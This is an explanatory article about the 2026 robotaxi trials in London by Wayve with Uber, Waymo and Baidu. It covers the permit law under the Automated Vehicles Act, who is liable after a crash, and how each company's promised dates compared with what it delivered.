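# The 2026 London robotaxi trials by Wayve, Waymo and Baidu

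## What was planned for London in 2026?

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers. Robotaxis already run commercially in several American and Chinese cities. In 2026 three developers planned to bring them to London: the British start-up Wayve, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology group Baidu. The British government encouraged them and promised a legal route for such cars to carry the public with nobody at the wheel. No European city had a driverless service of this kind in October 2026, according to *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), an inquiry report by the Transport Committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor.

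The Department for Transport (DfT), the national ministry responsible for self-driving vehicle law, dates the first British trials of self-driving cars to January 2015 in its press release *Driving innovation* (2025). *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026) reports that in 2023 Wayve's cars delivered groceries for the supermarket chain Asda around Park Royal in west London, with an Asda employee and a Wayve supervisor on board. The plans for 2026 added paying passengers and, eventually, cars with no one in the driver's seat.

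### Robotaxis, black cabs and private hire

On a supervised ride, software drives the car while a trained safety driver sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A ride is driverless only when nobody sits in that seat. Companies and journalists use the words more loosely. The London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026) gives "driverless taxis" and "robotaxis" as names for the same thing, and in many of the announcements of 2025 and 2026 it is unclear on first reading which kind of ride the company meant.

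Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from level zero (a human does all the driving) to level five (the car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions). Robotaxi companies aim for level four (L4), at which the technology is in control and very rarely needs a human. Lewis puts Waymo's American service at level four, and notes that the DfT has stopped using the levels. The levels are also a poor guide to whether a car has a safety driver, since a company may keep one on board while it tests a system designed to work without one.

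London already has two kinds of licensed car for hire. A black cab may pick up people who hail it in the street, and its driver has passed the Knowledge, a test of the city's streets that involves memorising hundreds of routes and takes years to complete (Chan, 2026, *Self-driving taxis hit London*). A private hire vehicle may carry only passengers who have booked in advance, through Uber for example, and it also needs a licensed driver. Wayve's cars on Uber hold private hire licences, so the law requires a human in each of them however well the software drives, as *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) points out.

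Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport authority, licenses black cabs and private hire vehicles but has less power over self-driving cars. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee, national government decides whether companies may test them on London's roads, and TfL has no say. National government also grants the permit for a driverless passenger service, but it needs TfL's consent to do so in London.

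### The developers and their partners

Wayve, based in Britain since 2017, fits its driving system to Ford Mustang Mach-E cars and finds passengers through Uber. Waymo takes bookings through its own app and uses electric Jaguar I-Paces, which the company Moove maintains. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has separate agreements with Uber and with Uber's American rival Lyft, which owns the taxi app Freenow.

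Uber therefore has a stake in two of the three London projects. *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026*, from newmobility.news, notes that Uber also works with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. In London, however, the two companies will compete for riders.

### The promised timetable

On 10 June 2025 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, announced that the government would bring pilots of self-driving passenger services forward by a year, to spring 2026. The pilots would let firms run small "taxi- and bus-like" services without a safety driver before the full Automated Vehicles Act took effect. Parliament passed the Act, which sets the framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, in May 2024, but the Department for Transport (DfT) did not expect it to take full effect before the second half of 2027. The DfT forecast that the industry could add £42 billion to the UK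 economy and create 38,000 jobs by 2035.

The DfT said only that people "could" be able to book such cars from spring 2026. Two days later, AFP's *Uber to launch self-driving taxis in London* (2025) reported more firmly that members of the public "will be able to book" them. Uber announced a London pilot alongside the government, with Wayve as its partner. Its cars would start with a human in the driver's seat and become driverless later.

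Waymo followed on 15 October 2025 with plans to expand to Europe by launching in London (Mathews, 2025). It intended to offer rides "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026, but still had to secure the necessary permissions (Waymo, 2025). It would first test a small fleet with safety drivers across 259 square kilometres, roughly a sixth of Greater London.

On 22 December 2025, Uber and Lyft each announced a London partnership with Baidu. Uber and Baidu expected to start testing in the first half of 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Uber and Lyft plan to bring robotaxis to London* (2025). They also expected to open a commercial service before the end of the year, according to Lew and Lung in *Uber, Lyft team up with Baidu to start robotaxi trials in UK*. Lyft planned to begin with dozens of cars and grow to hundreds, PhocusWire reported. Lyft's plan has since been delayed, and Baidu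 and Freenow now aim to carry the public in 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Baidu’s Apollo Go starts autonomous ride-hailing tests in London with Freenow*.

The most specific dates came from Waymo, at an event at London's Transport Museum on 28 January 2026. Reports of what the company promised there, or at briefings around the same time, do not agree:

- A pilot in April and a full public service "from as soon as September", according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Highways News' *Waymo to launch driverless taxis in UK in September* gives the same months.
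- A driverless launch by the fourth quarter, according to Muvija M and Carey (2026), in *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London by fourth quarter*, who had the date from Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe. Sky News' *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) also has "Q4".
- A passenger service by the third quarter, according to Chan, writing for the Associated Press on 23 February about what Waymo's representatives had told reporters the month before.

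Most of the disagreement goes away if September, the last month of the third quarter, was the earliest possible date and the fourth quarter was more likely. "By the third quarter" is harder to reconcile, because it turns what Road Safety GB reported as a best case into a deadline. Waymo's own written statements were vaguer than any of these. The company had said "in 2026" in October, and it said "this year" on 14 April, when it announced that its cars had begun driving themselves in London with specialists behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). Its spokesman Ethan Teicher told Sky News that even this depended on government approval.

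The government's dates were also hard to follow. Road Safety GB and Highways News both reported in January that it planned to change the regulations in the second half of 2026 but had set no specific date. Three weeks later a transport minister, Lord Hendy, said in a written answer that the permit scheme would arrive in spring (Parallel Parliament, *Taxis*, 2026). The DfT did open the scheme to applications on 22 May 2026, as it announced in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). But in June 2025 "spring 2026" had been the date for the pilots themselves, not for applications to run them. The DfT now said passengers could be booking journeys "later this year".

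Chan's February report covered all three projects while the spring date was still in place. Wayve would not discuss prices. Waymo's officials promised "competitive" fares but said the company can often charge a premium. They also played down the idea that many cars would suddenly appear, citing San Francisco, where they said the fleet numbered 1,000. London's black cab drivers were already sceptical.

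### What "government-backed pilot" meant

The U.K. government created a legal route for robotaxi trials and invited companies to use it. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the scheme as the first lawful way to operate self-driving vehicles in Britain without a safety driver. Each operator applies separately, uses its own cars, moves at its own pace, and must pass safety and cyber-security checks before it can carry anyone. Press reports of "the U.K. government's robotaxi trials" could wrongly suggest a single state-run experiment with three companies and a common starting date.

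Supervised testing did not depend on the scheme. It continued under an older code of practice, and a company could also charge for rides if it put a licensed driver in a licensed private hire vehicle. Wayve and Uber did this. The DfT had hinted at it in a May press release, which named Wayve as a company through which passengers might book self-driving journeys later in the year, but quoted Wayve's vice-president, Sarah Gates, promising only a "supervised passenger service".

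The DfT announced no public money for the operators, either in June 2025 or when it opened the scheme in May 2026. Lewis notes that the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles funds research projects at universities and private companies. That funding is separate from the passenger pilots. Government backing for the pilots consisted of new law, official approval and strong enthusiasm from ministers. In return, the DfT expected the pilots to provide evidence that would help it write the permanent rules.

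As of December 2026, Londoners can pay for a supervised ride in a Wayve car through Uber. Wayve (2026) announced the service on 3 September, and *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it still had licensed drivers on 1 November. There is no sign of the driverless service promised for the year, which *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) had already ruled out in September.

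## How can a self-driving taxi lawfully carry passengers?

British law gives a company three ways to run a self-driving car in London. It can test the car with a safety driver under a government code of practice. It can license the car for private hire and put a licensed driver in the driver's seat. Or it can apply for a permit for an automated passenger service (APS), which is the only way to carry the public with nobody at the wheel. According to Popa, no company had completed even the first stage of an APS application in London by 4 September 2026.

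| | Code of Practice | Private hire licensing | APS permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the car carry the public? | Not without a further licence or permit | Yes, if they book in advance | Yes |
| Who sits in the driver's seat? | A safety driver | A safety driver with a private hire licence | Nobody, or a safety driver |
| Who approves it? | Nobody in advance | TfL | The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, with TfL's consent; the car needs separate national approval |
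| Who is legally responsible? | The safety driver for the driving, the company for running a safe trial | The licensed driver | The permit holder for the service; the insurer pays for crashes that the car causes while driving itself |

### Testing under the Code of Practice

Companies that test without passengers need no special permit, but they follow the DfT's Code of Practice for Automated Vehicle Trialling. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter to the London Assembly's Transport Committee on the DfT's behalf, explains the arrangement. The car must be roadworthy and insured, like any other, and a person with the right driving licence must be ready to take control at any moment.

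Under the Code, companies should also train their safety drivers, record data, and talk to TfL, the police and the emergency services. They should write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the trial is safe enough. These expectations have no legal force of their own, but ignoring them may count against a company in court after a crash.

The Code does not rule out carrying passengers. A company that wants to carry them must also meet the licensing rules for the service it offers, so a taxi-like trial needs either a private hire licence or an APS permit.

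### Private hire licensing

Wayve and Uber chose private hire licensing. Software steers the car, but the driver must stay ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, much as any other Uber driver is.

Popa defends the choice, arguing that it lets the companies start trading at once and build up the driving record that a later permit application will need. That record can show how often safety drivers stepped in, but an applicant for a driverless service has to show that the car is safe without them.

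### Why driverless services have their own permit

Taxi and private hire law assumes that somebody is driving. Alexander (2025), announcing the consultation on permits in July 2025, explained that the permit scheme exists because those laws, and the law on buses, are hard to apply to a service without a driver. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, had reached the same view. In one of their examples, given by Connick, a car club lends people a car and a private hire firm sends one with a driver, but that distinction no longer holds once a car can drive itself to its destination.

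Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (sections 82 to 90) allows self-driving taxis to carry passengers under a permit. Section 82 allows the "appropriate national authority" to grant permits. Under section 90, that authority is the transport secretary for a taxi-like service in England. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles applications and issues permits on the transport secretary's behalf.

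Under section 83, a car does not count as a taxi, a private hire vehicle or a bus "for any purpose" while a permit holder is using it to run its service. The London taxi law of 1869 and the private hire law of 1998 therefore do not apply to the car, and it needs no licence from TfL. The exemption covers only the areas and vehicles named in the permit.

A permit can cover a car with a safety driver, but the government's pilot scheme excludes any car that needs one while its software is driving. Section 82 applies to vehicles on trial "with the aim of developing" autonomous ones, which covers cars that still need supervision. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles also made clear in its consultation that permits were not only for cars without a human driver. Under the pilot scheme, a company could still put a safety driver in a car that does not need one, perhaps for the first few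 months. If its car does need one, it can use private hire licensing instead, as Wayve does.

### How the permit rules became law

The Act left much of the detail to regulations. The government consulted on a draft from 21 July to 28 September 2025 and received 169 responses. About half came from individuals, 25 from local authorities, nine from operators of taxis, private hire vehicles and buses, and two from trade unions, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026).

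The DfT published that response on 23 April 2026 and laid the regulations before Parliament the same day, after making one change. The roads minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the final version allows the authorities to share more than safety information with the emergency services, so that crews know how to deal with these vehicles at an incident.

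The regulations took effect on 15 May. The UK Parliament's page on the *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* classes them as "made negative", which means that ministers sign them first and they stand unless either House votes to annul them. A week after they took effect, the House of Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) drew them to the special attention of the House. This alerts members to regulations they may want to examine but does not block them.

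Companies could legally apply from 15 May, a week before the DfT announced that applications were open. The rules took effect earlier than the second half of 2026, the timing reported in January, but the driverless pilots promised for the spring did not start at the same time.

### Getting the car approved

Applicants use the Department for Transport's guidance, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), published on 31 March. A driverless passenger service needs a permit and other approvals. According to *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), an outline of the process by the law firm Jones Day, these include vehicle approval and registration, a vehicle special order, and a formal listing of the car as self-driving.

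The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) leads the assessment of the car and its software, while the DVSA assesses the passenger service. They can work at the same time, and both expect long discussions with a company before it applies.

The car first needs an approval certificate, as a new car normally does before registration. The certificate can cover a whole model or a single vehicle. The DfT does not expect designs without a driver's seat or manual controls to pass, because the government has not yet adapted the approval rules to them. The first driverless taxis in London are therefore likely to have a steering wheel.

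Next comes the special order. British vehicle regulations from 1986 forbid leaving a motor vehicle unattended, and a driverless taxi is unattended by design. A special order under the Road Traffic Act 1988 can exempt specific cars from rules of this kind. The DfT has hung most of its safety assessment on this one exemption. To get it, a company must show that its software:

- is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver
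- can do all of the driving, safely and lawfully, with nobody controlling or monitoring it
- records data about its own safety performance
- has protection against cyber attack, including when the company updates it.

The company operating the cars must also be able to detect and respond to problems during a journey, whether they concern the car or the people in it. Under the guidance, staff in a remote control centre may give the software advice but may not go further. The company must have an emergency plan that covers how firefighters can stop the car from moving, get into it and free trapped passengers.

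The assessment begins with a preliminary check of whether the company is ready to apply formally, which sometimes includes a demonstration drive. This is probably the "stage one" that Popa described, though the guidance does not number its stages. Assessors then audit how the company develops and tests its software, examine its safety case, and run spot checks on real roads, on test tracks and in simulation. They also visit the company's operations before any cars go into service.

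Much of this follows a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation was not yet in force when the DfT issued its guidance, so the DfT warned applicants that its requirements might change.

If the VCA is satisfied, it issues the special order for individual cars, identified by chassis or registration number, and recommends that the transport secretary list them as self-driving under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The order has conditions, such as requiring the company to notify the VCA before making certain changes to hardware or software. The VCA decides case by case which changes count, which could matter a great deal to companies that update their software often.

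### Getting the service approved

The DVSA looks at the company as well as its plans. An applicant must be of good repute, have enough money to run the service properly, and show that it is competent to keep passengers safe. Under the Department for Transport guidance, an applicant's reputation may depend on its experience abroad and on whether any authority, such as a regulator in California or China, has suspended or withdrawn its licences.

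The application consists of many plans. An operational plan covers where the service will run, where idle cars will park and charge, how staff will handle complaints, and how disabled people will book and board. A separate safety plan covers evacuations, disruptive people, and what happens to passengers if the service fails mid-journey. The DfT suggests safeguards such as cameras and a panic button, and expects rules about children travelling in the cars.

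The permit holder remains responsible for any parts of the service it hires other companies to run, such as the booking system or the cleaning. This will matter in London, where the company that writes the software often doesn't take the bookings or look after the fleet.

If a company uses a safety driver in a taxi-like service under a permit, that person must hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence, though it need not come from London. Section 83 exempts the car from taxi law, but the DfT's guidance restores one of the main protections for passengers, because licensed drivers go through enhanced criminal record checks. About 90% of those who answered the consultation's question on this wanted safety drivers to have the same checks as taxi drivers.

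### Consent, consultation and disabled passengers

A taxi-like service in London also needs TfL's consent under section 85 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. If TfL does not answer a written request within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. Section 86 sets out the same procedure for bus-like services.

Section 87 requires the transport secretary to consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially, but these bodies cannot veto the permit. In London they could include individual boroughs, which manage many of the roads. If one of these bodies raises a problem that the applicant has not dealt with, the DVSA may delay the permit, add conditions or refuse it.

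Section 87 also requires the transport secretary to consider how far a permit is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide services for older and disabled passengers. This duty does not require every service to be accessible. A company could, in principle, get a permit for cars that a wheelchair user cannot board, provided it satisfied the DVSA in other ways.

Under the Act, every permit must require its holder to publish reports on what it does to meet the needs of older and disabled passengers and to keep all passengers safe. The DfT has also set up a non-statutory advisory panel on accessibility.

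### Conditions and reporting

Under section 82, a permit must state the areas, vehicles and period it covers, and any conditions. A company that breaks those limits loses the protection of section 83. A permit holder may also have to apply to change its permit if it alters the service in a way that would have affected the original decision.

The company has to report to the VCA and the DVSA about problems with the cars and with the service. The main deadlines in the Department for Transport guidance are short:

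- 24 hours for serious incidents, including collisions, injuries that need medical attention, fires, and near misses that could reasonably have led to a crash
- 72 hours for a first report of a cyber attack
- 30 days for fuller reports on safety incidents and cyber attacks.

Less serious matters, such as parking fines, must be reported "without unreasonable delay". The same applies to any incident that "may attract significant negative public attention", which presumably includes videos of a robotaxi blocking a junction.

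The DVSA will also collect routine figures, including how far the cars travel without passengers. The DfT wants further data on traffic flow, the role of remote staff and how the services fit in with public transport.

The public may not see everything that companies report, because section 88 makes it an offence to pass on information supplied under a permit condition unless regulations or another law allow it. The 2025 draft regulations allowed disclosure in six circumstances. One covered safety incidents, if the information was factual and releasing it was in the public interest. Several groups that responded to the consultation wanted more openness. For example, some legal respondents wanted companies to report near misses, such as sudden braking, and safety information to be public. Technology companies wanted protection for commercial secrets.

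### How a company could lose its permit

Section 89 allows the government to set rules for varying, suspending or withdrawing a permit. The Department for Transport proposed a long list of grounds for doing so and decided to keep its approach after the consultation. The grounds include breaking a permit condition, giving false information in the application (even by accident), and committing serious or repeated traffic offences. They also include serious safety concerns, causing an unacceptable delay to an emergency crew, and failing to meet an expectation the company stated in its application.

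The DVSA must normally give the company notice and let it respond before taking action. In an urgent case, the DVSA can suspend the permit first and hear the company's arguments later. In the consultation, 81% of those who answered supported this. One technology developer objected that a sudden suspension could threaten the survival of a business and asked the DfT to define "urgent". A local authority, by contrast, wanted councils and the police to be able to stop a service immediately, without having to persuade the transport secretary first.

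A company that disagrees with a DVSA decision has 28 days to ask for a review, but the DVSA carries out the review itself. Critics pointed out that taxi and private hire operators can appeal to a magistrates' court, and that the Law Commissions had recommended a tribunal. The DfT replied that an internal review was proportionate for early pilots and that it would learn from experience. The critics have the stronger argument, because a permit could be worth a lot of money and the DVSA is not independent when it reviews its own decisions. However, only a few companies are likely to apply during the pilots.

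For now, the DVSA cannot fine anyone under the permit scheme. Section 84 provides for civil penalties, but the DfT will not introduce fines until the whole Act is in force. One respondent said a fine would be a sensible response when a car stops in a yellow box junction, whereas changing or suspending the company's permit seemed excessive.

### How long a permit lasts and what it costs

A permit can last up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence. Of the 136 people and organisations that answered the consultation question on this limit, 52% agreed with it and 36% did not. Most critics wanted shorter permits because the technology changes quickly.

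Pilot permits will last around 12 to 18 months. The Department for Transport has not written this into the regulations, so it can change the length without going back to Parliament.

A company must apply to renew its permit between six and two months before it expires. With a 12-month permit, it would have to apply six to ten months into its service, when it might have little evidence to offer. If it applies on time but the DVSA hasn't decided when the permit expires, the old permit continues until the DVSA decides or the five-year limit is reached. Only 47% of respondents supported this extension. Some suspected that companies would deliberately delay the process, and the DfT answered that it could withdraw the permit of any company that did so.

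Applications are free during the pilots. More respondents opposed this (46%) than supported it (40%), and 12 of the 17 local authorities that answered were against. The authorities were mostly worried about paying for their own part in the process. A trade journal for taxi and private hire drivers called it unfair that large multinational companies would pay nothing while the drivers competing with them paid for their licences. The DfT said it does not yet know what the scheme costs to run. It intends to charge fees once the full Act is in force, after another consultation.

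### What the full Act will add in 2027

The rest of the Automated Vehicles Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027, a date the DfT repeated in April and June 2026. The guidance for applicants gives "late 2027", which suggests it may not happen as early as July.

The biggest change will be a permanent system for authorising self-driving vehicles under section 3 of the Act, which will replace today's listing under the 2018 law. A company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. When the Bill was in the House of Lords in 2023, the government presented this as the first time British law would let a company take on such responsibility, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2023). Companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board will also need an operator's licence under section 12.

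Authorised vehicles must be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but the government still has to settle the details of this standard. It is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is close to the existing legal test for careless driving, under which anyone who drives below the standard of a competent and careful driver can be prosecuted. The pilots use the same standard, but it doesn't specify a crash rate, so regulators must decide what evidence would show that a car has met it.

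In June 2026, the DfT opened a consultation on a draft statement of safety principles, with a closing date in September. Beyond The Vote (2026), summarising a letter from Lightwood to the House of Commons Transport Committee, lists the draft's five themes as controlling the vehicle, spotting and anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. An earlier call for evidence on the wider regulations closed in March.

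Rules on advertising are also coming. The Act restricts certain terms to authorised vehicles and prohibits marketing that could confuse people about what a car can do by itself. In July Lightwood wrote to MPs about regulations to put this into practice, which most consultation respondents had welcomed, according to Beyond The Vote's summary, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). There will be much to correct, because companies and newspapers have used "driverless" loosely in London.

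The pilots may well overlap with the new system. An 18-month permit starting in January 2027 would last until mid-2028, several months after the government expects to start authorising vehicles.

### Who is liable after a crash?

If a Wayve car on Uber hits a cyclist while its software is driving, the licensed driver is legally responsible for the car. The cyclist can therefore claim against the driver, and the motor insurer would normally pay, as after any other crash.

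Section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer directly liable when a listed car causes a crash while driving itself. The victim does not have to work out whether a faulty sensor, bad software or poor maintenance was the cause. After paying the victim, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Department for Transport expects every applicant for a driverless pilot to have insurance that covers this liability.

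Under the 2018 Act, a car is "driving itself" only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. If a safety driver has to watch the road, the car is not driving itself, even if the driver never touches the wheel. A cyclist's legal claims could therefore depend on whether the robotaxi needed monitoring, even if the cyclist could not see the difference.

In February 2026, a peer asked the government who was liable when autonomous vehicles committed traffic offences. Lord Hendy's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2026), cited the Automated Vehicles Act. Once the Act is fully in force, a person in the driver's seat will not be responsible for how the car drives in self-driving mode. Until then, if a driverless pilot car runs a red light, the police will have no driver to prosecute, and the DfT's strongest sanction will be to take the car off the road.

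## What has each company done on London's streets?

Wayve is the only one of the three companies that has carried paying passengers in London. Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars on 3 September 2026, with a safety driver in every car. Waymo's software has driven on London's roads since April and Baidu's since July, both with safety drivers and without passengers. All three projects have missed at least one of their original dates.

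### Wayve and Uber: the August licences

In February, Wayve was testing its Ford Mustangs in London traffic ahead of the government's pilots (Chan, 2026). Before Uber could sell rides in them, it had to satisfy the "triple lock" of private hire law, which requires the operator, driver and car all to hold licences from the same authority. Uber and Wayve's safety drivers already had their licences, according to New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026), but the cars still needed theirs.

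TfL licensed the cars in early August. On 5 August, Caroline Russell, who chairs the Transport Committee, described the terms as "up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year" (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026).

Uber said inspectors had confirmed that the cars met all of TfL's policy and safety standards (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). However, TfL told New Mobility News that it had licensed them as private hire vehicles, not as automated ones, so the licences aren't evidence that TfL thinks the software could drive safely on its own.

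If the year runs from August 2026, the approval will end in August 2027, about when the government expects the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act to take effect. Wayve and Uber would then need to renew the licences or have a permit for a driverless service.

About 100,000 people had registered interest in robotaxis. Uber had told Ingham that it would offer rides to some of them "later this summer", before a full public launch. It opened the service to the public about four weeks after TfL granted the licences.

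### How a passenger gets a Wayve ride

Passengers book an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort as usual, and the app may match them with a Wayve car. They can accept the match or switch to a conventional car at any point before the Wayve car arrives. The app shows the fare in advance, and Wayve promises its rides cost nothing extra.

Passengers pay the same fare for a Wayve car as for an ordinary ride, so price gives them no reason to choose or avoid the Wayve car. Each Wayve ride probably costs the companies more to provide, because they have to pay for a safety driver as well as the self-driving equipment.

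When the car arrives, the passenger can unlock the doors and start the trip from the Uber app. The passenger can also start the trip from a screen inside the car, which is available in 64 languages and shows the planned route. A driverless car would need features like these, and the companies can find out whether passengers understand them while a safety driver is there to help.

The cars can go anywhere in Greater London except Heathrow and London City airports. That area is about six times the size of the one Waymo announced for its first tests.

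### What the safety driver does

The safety driver can grab the wheel or tap the brakes if there is a problem, according to the Associated Press report *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

The driver does not seem to have to hold the wheel. Two days before the launch, a New York Times reporter rode through Westminster in a Wayve car while the driver kept his hands on his lap. An Associated Press photograph from the same day shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene.

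Safety drivers sometimes have to step in. A black cab driver told the New York Times that in August two self-driving cars met head-on in a one-lane road near Tower Bridge and held up traffic until their safety drivers took over. He did not say whose cars they were.

### Were there 12 cars or 15?

TfL approved up to 15 cars, but fewer were running when the service opened. Kersley reported 12. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a "small fleet" on the road and approval for up to 15. The Irish Times reported that 15 cars were available to passengers, but this was probably the approved number.

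Either figure is very small. Kersley compared the 12 cars with the 45,000 other licensed drivers on Uber's London app, which works out to about one car for every 3,750 drivers. That ratio may understate Wayve's share of rides, because those drivers do not all work at once and a Wayve car could run for longer hours if safety drivers took turns. Even so, most people who use Uber in London have probably never been offered a Wayve ride.

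Uber plans to add cars gradually. "It's going to be a phased deployment, so we're going to start off small," Wendy Lee, its head of product, told AFP, according to *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* in Hürriyet Daily News. The August approval allows only three more cars than Kersley counted, so any larger fleet will need another decision from TfL. It is unclear how many cars are running now, how many rides they have given, or whether they have been in any collisions.

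### Why "driverless" was the wrong word

Every car in the September service had a licensed driver in the front seat, as the law required, so headlines that called the service driverless were wrong. Some newsrooms made the driver's presence clear, including CBS News in *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026).

The companies' publicity made the mistake easy to make. Wayve headlined its press release "Wayve and Uber Launch First-Ever Autonomous Rides in the UK" and put the word "supervised" in the first sentence underneath. Kersley reported that initial invitations to the launch party also promised "autonomous rides in the city for the first time".

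The software steered, braked and chose its path, so "autonomous" is a fair description of what it was doing, but readers can't tell from the word whether anyone was sitting in the driver's seat. In August, Russell said Uber and Wayve would start "without actually operating in fully autonomous mode". That is correct if "fully" means without supervision, but it could wrongly suggest that a human would be doing the driving.

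The distinction matters for judging the trial, because a smooth supervised ride shows only what the software and the driver can do together.

### How Wayve's record compares with its promises

Uber and Wayve announced their pilot in June 2025 and have delivered the supervised part, about three months after the government's spring date. They also kept Wayve's more modest May 2026 promise of a supervised service only.

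Neither company has given a new date for driverless rides. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, called the launch "one milestone in a continuing long journey" and declined to estimate when regulators would allow wider deployment. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told the Associated Press that the approval process was "still playing out". Analysts cited by the New York Times thought wider deployment might not come until 2027 or even 2028. On 1 November, EconoTimes still described the rollout as limited.

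### Waymo: from mapping to supervised driving

Waymo had cars on London's public roads by 9 January 2026, according to *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London* (Stonham, 2026). At the end of that month, it had about 24 cars in the city. Sky News reported that humans were driving them to map the streets and collect data, and that tests with safety drivers would come next.

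Particle.news' *Waymo Sets Q4 2026 Target for Driverless Taxis in London*, a summary of other outlets' coverage, instead described the 24 Jaguars as already testing "with safety drivers". Sky's account is more likely to be right, because Waymo says its autonomous driving in London began in April. Before then, people drove the cars manually.

When Waymo announced that step on 14 April, it said it had tested its system on a closed course and its staff had driven "tens of thousands of miles" by hand on London roads. It used the data from those drives to build a simulated London in which to train the software. After that, it let the software drive on real streets with trained specialists behind the wheel.

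The manual mileage was small compared with the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in America without a driver. But the London driving was meant to give the software initial information about an unfamiliar city.

Waymo has a larger test fleet in London than Wayve, whose cars are the only ones the public can use. Waymo's fleet grew quickly, reaching 100 vehicles by June, all running without passengers and with a driver at the wheel, according to a call for evidence for the Transport Committee's inquiry (London Assembly, 2026). That is more than six times as many cars as TfL has approved for Wayve's service, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because a company doesn't need private hire licences for cars that carry no passengers.

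Waymo reportedly drives in about 20 of London's 32 boroughs. Particle.news gave roughly 19 in January, while Briefly's *The 20 London boroughs that will be the first* gives 20. Twenty whole boroughs would cover far more than the 259 square kilometres that Waymo announced in October 2025, so unless it has enlarged that area, it must be testing in only parts of many of them. Its test cars typically run 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

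### What became of Waymo's April pilot and September launch?

In April 2026, Waymo's software was only beginning to drive in London, and no members of the public were on board. The company still planned to remove the human safety driver later in the year, according to The Independent's *Waymo brings self-driving taxis to its newest city to begin testing* (2026). Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the core driving AI was performing well.

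Waymo opened driverless services in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, and in Las Vegas within a fortnight. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) compares these launches with the company's missed London date. Waymo was clearly able to open several new cities at once, and the delay in London had a more local cause. Popa noted that as of late August, none of the three approvals a driverless service needs there was in place.

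Waymo's later target, the fourth quarter of 2026, has not quite expired but looks out of reach. FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026), a forecasting page that gathers news reports, gives this sequence for the autumn:

- On 24 September, Waymo confirmed that it would apply for an APS permit but gave no launch date.
- On 21 October, TfL reported that it had received no request for consent and that no vehicle had been listed as self-driving.
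- On 6 November, the DVSA refused to confirm whether it held an application from Waymo.
- On 20 November, the Transport Secretary met Waymo to discuss the trials.
- On 25 November, Waymo's UK website still read "We are not yet offering commercial rides".

The DVSA's refusal does not show that Waymo has failed to apply. But TfL has up to six weeks to answer a request for consent, and less than four weeks of the year remain. Even if Waymo asked now, it would need an unusually quick answer as well as the two national approvals.

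All of Waymo's London tests up to late November had a safety driver on board, according to FutureSearch. Its forecaster thinks a paid driverless service is unlikely before mid-2027 and most plausible in early 2028. That assumes the national approvals arrive in the first three quarters of 2027 and Waymo then spends months on tests without safety drivers and on free or staff-only rides. This is one forecaster's judgement, but analysts gave the New York Times a similar estimate in September.

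Waymo's service may be less useful when it opens than Wayve's is now. In January, Waymo planned to start in a small area without airport drop-offs, according to Particle.news. In April, the company reported that airports were among the places Londoners most wanted its cars to take them.

### Baidu: tests in Brent

Baidu began testing in London on 28 July 2026 with Lyft's Freenow. It is using Apollo RT6 cars, a model from its robotaxi service, with safety operators on board. The first trials are in Brent, a north-west London borough with both urban and suburban roads. Baidu called them the first road tests of a Chinese self-driving vehicle in London, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

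Dent (2026) wrote in *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* that Baidu had started "as it promised last year". But under the timetable Baidu had shared with Uber, the first tests were due in the first half of 2026, so it started slightly late.

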